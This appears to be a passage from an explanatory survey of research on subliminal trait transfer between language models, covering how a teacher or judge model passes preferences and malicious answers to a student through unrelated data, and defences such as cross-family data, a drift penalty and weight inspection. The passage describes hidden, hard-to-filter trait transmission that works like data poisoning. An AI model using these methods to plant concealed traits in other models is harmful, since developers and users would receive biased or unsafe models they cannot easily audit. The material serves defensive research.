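Much of what students picked up from their teachers was the topic, regardless of the teacher's opinion of it. When asked which animal they loved, students named a cat 39% of the time if their teacher hated cats and 42% if it loved them, compared with 8% for the original model. This fits the idea of entangled tokens, since the prompts for both kinds of teacher mention cats. But opinion mattered for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

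*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trains a student model without showing it any text from the teacher, which acts only as a judge. The student writes eight lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge, a model with a favourite animal, scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes the lists with above-average scores more likely.

To isolate the trait, they paired each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal, such as a tiger instead of an elephant. At the first training step, the difference between the two students is roughly proportional to

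$$\sum_{c} d(c)\,k(c)$$

where *d*(*c*) is how much more the elephant judge favours list *c* than the tiger judge does, and *k*(*c*) is how closely making that list more likely goes with preferring elephants. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the animal in the prompt shifted how large the judge liked them to be.

The judges shared the students' base models. Kim and Choi found a significant effect in the judge's direction in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of list. When they removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared in both combinations tested, though the students still changed as much overall. This result is good evidence that the score carries the trait.

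The effects were small. In the significant cases, the odds of one animal's name against the other differed by about 2% to 18% between the paired students, and their answers did not change significantly after correction for multiple tests. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers shifted some students' descriptions of themselves, but the implied choices moved by at most one percentage point. In two of twelve such combinations, the student ended up further from the judge's preference. Each list's score was the exact probability the judge assigned to it, and a judge that gives a grade from one to ten would probably transmit less.

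### Defences

The simplest defence is to generate the data with a model whose base differs from the student's. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma, even selecting for each student the examples that most resembled the trait according to that student. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of answers after training on their own base model's output, but in 1% to 2% after training on another family's. Qwen gave malicious answers 45% of the time after training on its own output, and at most 0.4% of the time after training on output from the other two. The letter-counting skill did not pass from Qwen to a Nemotron model either, although Nemotron could learn it from direct examples.

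Using a different judge also seems to help. Kim and Choi found no significant effect with judges from another family, though they used fewer runs per combination. In the comparison of prompted judges on matching runs, the average effect fell from 0.013 to 0.002 on their scale. Larger judges had no significant effect either, even when they came from the student's own family.

Using a different base model is not a complete defence, because visible biases can still pass between any two models. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions. They cite other studies in which filtering failed and in which a trait survived rewording.

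A developer who knows which trait to fear can act during training. Besides masking the few tokens that differ, one can limit the drift directly. Liu and colleagues estimate how far the student has moved along the trait direction, written δ, and add a penalty when it leaves a narrow band between τ_low and τ_high:

$$L=L_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\big[\max(0,\ \delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\big]$$

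Inside the band, training proceeds as usual. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B displayed each trait.

| Trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy on the number task by at most 0.14 percentage points, but it lowered Llama's by about four points with the animal traits. A general penalty for moving away from the original model suppressed Qwen's malicious answers equally well only when it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a trait could return by another route during longer training.

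A developer could also search the data for examples with a large gap *G* and remove them, since Qwen students trained on the examples with the largest gaps showed the traits most. But calculating *G* requires a prompt that describes the trait. Amjith and colleagues cite a method from Nathan Hu and colleagues that uses the data a teacher wrote to search for a prompt that reveals the teacher's trait.

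A student's trained weights can also reveal an unknown trait. Amjith and colleagues compared a student's LoRA weights with the base model's internal directions for 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The test also almost perfectly separated students with a trait from those trained on ordinary number lists. It works less well when the teacher hated something, because words such as "disgusting" rank first. It would probably also work poorly for a skill or a backdoor, which no single word describes.

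Egan and colleagues want to remove an unknown trait as well as find it. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each and compare the changes in the weights. Skills should vary from task to task, while a trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree. The method takes the average change Δ̄ and divides out the variation between tasks, measured by the matrix *S*:

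$$\hat u\ \propto\ S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose a skill contributes 10 on average with a variance of 25, and a trait contributes 1 with a variance of 0.01. The average change is mostly skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 10/25 = 0.4 for the skill and 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait, so the resulting direction is almost entirely the trait. A developer can then exaggerate this direction in the model to see what it does, and subtract it if it is unwanted.

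On seven tasks, the method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and suppressed them with almost no loss in performance. Like the other tests here, this one is limited because a favourite animal is much simpler than a hidden political bias. The method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no trait to pass on, so a person still has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour is a problem.
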